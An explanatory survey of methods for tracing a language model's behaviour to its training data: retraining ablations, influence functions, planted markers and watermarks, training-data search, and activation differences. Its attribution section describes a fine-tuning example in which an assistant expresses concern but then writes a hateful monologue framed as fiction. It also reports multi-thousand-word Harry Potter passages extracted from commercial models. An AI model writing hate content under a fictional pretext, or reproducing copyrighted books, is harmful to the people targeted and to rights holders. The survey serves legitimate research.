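A single comparison can mislead because, as Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) point out in *MAGIC*, the same data can produce different models, depending on the random starting parameters and the order of the texts. If two more models trained on all the data opened 1.6% and 2.4% of their answers with a compliment, a fall from 2% to 1.8% after removing a dataset would be weak evidence that the dataset had an effect. An investigator can train several models with the dataset and several without it, then compare the averages to see what the developer's training procedure usually produces. To find out what would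 have happened to one particular model without the dataset, the investigator has to keep the starting parameters and the order of the remaining texts the same.

Removing data also shortens training, so a good control is to remove an equally large random sample of other text and retrain on the rest.

These checks take a lot of computation. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of 50 training texts on GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters. For each of 50 random seeds, they trained one model on a set of 1,024 texts and 50 more models, each with a different one of the 50 texts removed, for a total of 2,550 training runs. Nobody could do this for the full pretraining of a large commercial model. A developer can instead test smaller models, which may behave differently, or repeat only the suspected training stage, such as the reinforcement learning that OpenAI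 blamed for the goblins.

### Sources that repeat each other

Removing one source at a time can hide an effect that two sources share. Suppose datasets A and B both contain many answers that begin with compliments:

| Training data | Answers that open with a compliment | Effect of what was removed |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2.0% | None |
| Without A | 1.9% | 0.05 |
| Without B | 1.9% | 0.05 |
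| Without A and B | 0.1% | 3.00 |

An investigator who stopped after the third row would conclude that neither dataset mattered.

Real training data has this problem even when the investigator searches for duplicates. For *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a model from scratch and gave it the first 25 tokens of each training document. They collected the cases where it produced the next 25 tokens exactly, deleted every exact copy of those 50-token passages, and trained a new model on what remained. The new model still completed about 40% of the passages word for word. When they also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%. The new model had learned many of these passages from near-duplicates and shorter fragments, and others followed a predictable pattern, such as counting.

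Facts are harder still to remove, because so many sentences contain clues to them. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on Wikipedia and tested it on 3,221 facts that the text supported, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. The model knew about 660 of them. The researchers then deleted every sentence that contained both names in a known fact, along with sentences that contained only one if that name was fairly rare. The retrained model failed on only 261 of the facts the original had known. It also got right some facts that the original had missed, apparently because it no longer confused the answers with deleted names. Overall accuracy therefore fell by only 3.2 percentage points, which understates the deletion's effect.

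Removal worked better for a rule of grammar. Words like "anymore" normally need a negative, as in "I'm not playing anymore". A model trained on 5.6 billion tokens preferred the correct sentence in 86% of test pairs. After the researchers removed sentences with correct uses of such words from the training data, this fell to 54%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

### Estimating the effect from gradients

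Influence functions estimate the effect of removing a training text without retraining. The usual formula for the influence of a training text z on an answer q is

influence = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where L is the loss, the score for prediction errors. The gradient ∇L(z) is a list with one number for each parameter, giving the change in the loss on z if that parameter rose slightly. It therefore describes how z pulls on the parameters during training. H, called the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse turns the pull into an expected movement, which is small where the loss curves steeply and large where it is nearly flat. The gradient for q then converts that movement into a change in the loss on q. Dividing the result by the number of training texts gives the estimated rise in the loss on q if z had been missing.

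Take a model with two parameters. Let the gradient be (2, 1) for the answer and (1, −1) for the training text, with a curvature of 4 for the first parameter and 1 for the second. The influence is

(2 × 1) / 4 + (1 × −1) / 1 = −0.5

so the text made the answer slightly less likely. Without the curvature, the result would be 2 − 1 = 1, which has the opposite sign.

For simple models with one best setting of the parameters, the formula closely approximates the effect of retraining without one text. Language models don't meet its assumptions, partly because developers rarely train them until the loss stops falling. According to *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), the score for a neural network measures how the trained model responds to giving a text more weight and doesn't directly predict the result of retraining without it.

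The Hessian is also far too large to calculate. For a model with a billion parameters, it would have a billion rows and a billion columns, so researchers use approximations. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied one to models with up to 52 billion parameters, when the previous record was 300 million. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that influence scores performed poorly on three tasks, and gave approximation error as one possible reason.

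Ilyas and Engstrom's method starts from the finished model's loss on one answer and works backward through the whole training run, adding up how much each text's weight contributed at each step. This avoids the Hessian and gives the exact effect of a very small change in each text's weight. In practice it takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and the investigator has to repeat it for each answer.

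### How well the estimates predict retraining

To test an estimate, researchers remove many random subsets of the training data, retrain the model each time, and use rank correlation to compare the predicted changes in loss with the actual ones. A correlation of 1 means the method put all the changes in the right order, and 0 means its ordering was no better than chance.

The exact method does extremely well on this test. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this on another model, then tried to reduce the computation it needs by having several answers share one backward pass. Methods that approximate the influence formula are much less accurate. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports a best score of 0.11 for a very small model, after a wide search for good settings.

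| Method | Model | Training data removed | Correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact influence, Ilyas and Engstrom | Gemma-2B, fine-tuned on instructions | 1% | 0.97 |
| Exact influence, Chen and colleagues | 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on short stories | 1% | 0.995 |
| A tenth as many backward passes, Chen and colleagues | The same | 1% | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC, an approximation tested by Li and colleagues | GPT-2 small, trained on Wikipedia text | 50% | 0.39 |
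| LoRIF, Li and colleagues' own approximation | The same | 50% | 0.34 |
| Bayesian influence functions | Pythia-14M, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text | 50% | 0.11 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because removing half the data is a harder test than removing 1%. Still, a correlation of 0.39 is low. If it behaved like an ordinary correlation, the predictions would explain only about 15% of the variation in the actual changes. LoRIF's correlation was about the same, 0.40, in the 2,550-run experiment on single texts.

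Even the exact method may fail to predict the effect of removing a whole source, which is what an investigator cares about most. It adds up the separate effects of removing each text, and Ilyas and Engstrom found that it became less accurate as they removed more data. In the example with two datasets, adding the separate effects would give 0.10 instead of 3.00. The near-perfect scores come from random removals of 1%, which usually leave most copies of any repeated text in place. These language-model tests also covered only fine-tuning.

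Repetition also makes the approximate methods less accurate. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value. They knew which documents taught each fact, so they could check how many of those documents each method ranked at the top. One method, TRAK, found about 90% of them when each fact had one document, but fewer than 10% when each fact had 50. EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. A plain search for matching words did well throughout, because each invented function had a unique name.

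Yu and colleagues traced part of the problem to the gradients. When a model predicts a token with probability p, the standard loss scales that token's gradient in proportion to 1 − p. A token predicted with 99% confidence therefore contributes almost nothing, even if it states the fact in question. Scoring also usually averages over the whole document, which dilutes the few tokens that matter. Correcting both problems raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods, so poor results with older versions may understate how well influence functions can work.

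Even if its predictions are rough, a ranking could help an investigator choose which texts to remove in a proper retraining test. For each of ten test passages, Li and colleagues removed the 1% of training texts that LoRIF ranked as most helpful and retrained the model. Its perplexity on the passage, a measure of how badly it predicts the text, rose by 2.9 on average. Removing the 1% ranked as least helpful lowered it by 0.7.

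### Influential text that looks unrelated

Li and colleagues also looked for texts that influenced many answers from Olmo 3 7B without resembling them. One was a fine-tuning example in which a user asks for a hateful monologue, presented as fiction from the distant future, and the assistant expresses concern but then writes the monologue. LoRIF and another influence method both ranked this example first for various answers, including one on the psychological effects of verbal abuse and one on a negligence case. The model may have learned from this example a general way of handling sensitive requests.

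A search for text that the model represents similarly internally found examples closer to the topics of these answers than LoRIF did, but those examples had much less effect. Li and colleagues measured how much one more training step on the retrieved texts raised the probability of the answer. Across 1,000 answers, the similarity search scored 0.14 and LoRIF scored 0.99.

The researchers went looking for a case like the hateful monologue, and they did not retrain the model without it. Influence and resemblance also agree fairly often. When another language model rated the top text's relevance to each answer from 1 to 5, LoRIF averaged 3.04 and the similarity search 2.83.

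Sindlinger and colleagues had a firmer basis for their comparison because they examined only facts that the model lost after retraining. Of the ten texts ranked as most influential for each fact, on average 19% named both parts of the fact and 66% named only one. For the fact that Paris is the capital of France, a sentence that mentioned Paris but not France could rank highly. Some of these texts may have helped the model learn the fact, but others probably ranked highly because of a flaw in the scoring, which favours very short texts. Fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." ranked surprisingly high.

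### Markers planted in advance

Before releasing a dataset, its owner can prepare a test of whether a model has trained on it. Suppose a publisher generates 1,000 random strings, picks one at random, hides it in its articles and keeps the other 999 private. The publisher later ranks all 1,000 by the probability the model assigns them. If the model never trained on the articles, the hidden string is equally likely to take any rank. It will rank first one time in 1,000, so a publisher who accuses a developer only when it ranks first has a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

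The lottery is essential to this guarantee. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) explains that ordinary membership tests lack it because nobody chose the suspected text at random from a known set of alternatives. If the publisher compared its old articles with newer ones, a model might assign higher probability to the old ones just because its training data didn't mention the people and events in the new ones.

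A marker can also be a pattern of small random changes to the documents, called a data watermark. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (2024) combines such changes with a statistical test. With several markers, the owner can compare the probabilities that a model gives to the planted strings with those it gives to similar unplanted ones. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) turns this comparison into a score:

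score = Φ⁻¹(1 − p)

Here p is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference this large, and Φ⁻¹ converts it into a distance from the average on a bell curve. Accepting scores above 1.645 gives a false-positive rate of about 5%, and raising the threshold to 2.326 lowers the rate to about 1%. If p is 0.004, the score is 2.65, which passes both thresholds. These rates apply to a single test, so someone who tests 20 models whose attributions are false should expect one false positive at the 5% level.

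The false-negative rate is harder to control, because a model may train on a marker and retain nothing of it. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) studied this with matched pairs of models. Both models in a pair trained on the same web text, but one also trained on book passages, biographies and test questions that the researchers had inserted. They randomly chose how often each text appeared, from 0 to 256 times. The insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller training set, which had 100 billion tokens.

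Models memorized a text better when it made up a larger share of the training data, so the same number of copies had less effect in a collection of 500 billion tokens than in a smaller one. Models could also forget text that appeared early in training and never again. A publisher with a few marked pages in a very large collection may therefore find no trace of them, even if the developer trained on every page.

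A positive result shows that the model trained on the marked text, possibly through someone else's copy, but not that the text affected any particular behaviour.

### Searching the training text

If the training data is open, an investigator can simply search it. *OLMoTrace* does this for several OLMo models, covering trillions of tokens from every stage of training, and takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of 450 tokens. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) describes a similar tool that follows the same basic steps:

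1. For each token in the answer, find the longest passage starting there that occurs word for word in the training data. Discard any passage that lies inside a longer one.
2. Look for the rarest passages, using the product of their tokens' individual frequencies. Three words that each make up a thousandth of the data score one in a billion, while three that each make up a twentieth score one in 8,000.
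3. Retrieve the documents that contain the remaining passages.

OLMoTrace also merges overlapping passages, which can give a false impression of copying. If one document contains "the cat sat on the" and another contains "on the warm roof", OLMoTrace may highlight "the cat sat on the warm roof" even though no document has the whole phrase. An investigator should open the documents before claiming a match.

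A true match shows that the model could have learned the wording from that document, but not that it did, or that the document influenced the substance of the answer. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on a model's moral judgements and found that 86% of the matching tokens were in the reasoning before the judgement, 12% in the explanation and about 1% in the decision itself. The decision's share was bound to be small because a decision takes only a few words, but most matches may still lie outside the part of an answer that an investigator wants to explain.

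An exact search also misses text that has changed slightly. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code in which the names of variables and functions had changed. OLMoTrace did well on pieces of seven tokens, which rarely contained a changed name. On pieces longer than 15 tokens, it did much worse than a method that compares overlapping sets of small fragments, because every new name broke the match. Searching the number lists in the subliminal learning experiments would also have found nothing about owls.

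### When models copy word for word

The closest a model comes to a copied verse is a long passage that it reproduces from its training data. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports the longest nearly exact passages of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* that its researchers obtained from four commercial models:

| Model | Longest passage |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9,070 words |
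| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6,658 words |
| Grok 3 | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 821 words |

No model could write 821 words of a particular novel by coincidence, so the wording must have come from the book, directly or through copies. But we can't tell from the passage which dataset it came from. A famous novel may be in a collection of books and on pirate websites, and be quoted thousands of times elsewhere. Critics face a milder form of this problem when two surviving texts share a verse, because the author of a third text could have copied it from either.

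A model can also complete a passage without having seen the whole of it. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on fragments or otherwise altered versions of six texts, after making sure that the training data contained no long exact match, and the models still completed the texts. Someone who had the original text had to prepare the data deliberately, so this is an unlikely explanation when a model completes pages of a novel. But a word-for-word completion can't prove that a particular document was in the training data.

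Repetition makes copying more likely, as the Hubble models show. Models often copy text with small changes, so counting only exact copies can seriously underestimate how much a model has retained. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports that Llama 2 70B had a 0.07% probability of continuing one passage from Virginia Woolf's *Orlando* exactly, but a 41% probability of continuing it with no more than five small edits.

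### Traces in a model's activations

As a model processes text, it calculates internal numbers called activations. An investigator who has a model from before and after fine-tuning can give both versions the same text and subtract one version's activations from the other's. The difference reflects what fine-tuning changed. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) argues that these differences reveal what the fine-tuning data was about when that data is narrow.

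This could help when an investigator has no training data to search, but it requires the parameters of both versions. It also probably works best on the data that is easiest to recognise. Fine-tuning only on cooking recipes may change a model in one obvious way, while fine-tuning on a hundred different collections changes it in many ways at once. Even a clear trace of recipes would not show which recipe collection the developer used.

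Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Inner-Probe*, used a single model's activations to identify which part of the training data a text was connected with. They gave the model labelled text from several parts of its training data, such as the works of particular authors, and trained a small classifier on the activations from its attention layers, which combine information from different words. The classifier was more than 94.9% accurate.

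That figure measures something weaker than the training data's influence on the output. The researchers prompted the model with a passage from one part of the data and labeled the continuation as coming from the same part. But a continuation of a detective novel will resemble detective fiction regardless of which books the model learned from. Ma and colleagues also compared activations from models that had and had not trained on the text, and found extra structure in those that had. However, one group consisted of GPT-type models and the other was BERT, so the difference may come from the models' designs rather than their training data.

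### Choosing a check

| Question | Check | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Would the behaviour change without this source? | Retrain without the source, several times, and also without any sources that repeat it | All the training data, the training procedure and enough computing power |
| Which training texts are worth removing first? | Influence functions | The model's parameters and the candidate texts; the exact method also needs a repeatable training run |
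| Did the model train on this owner's documents? | Planted markers | Markers chosen at random before release, and the probabilities the model gives them |
| Was this wording in the training data? | Text search | A searchable copy of the data |
| What was a narrow fine-tuning dataset about? | Differences in activations | The model's parameters before and after fine-tuning |
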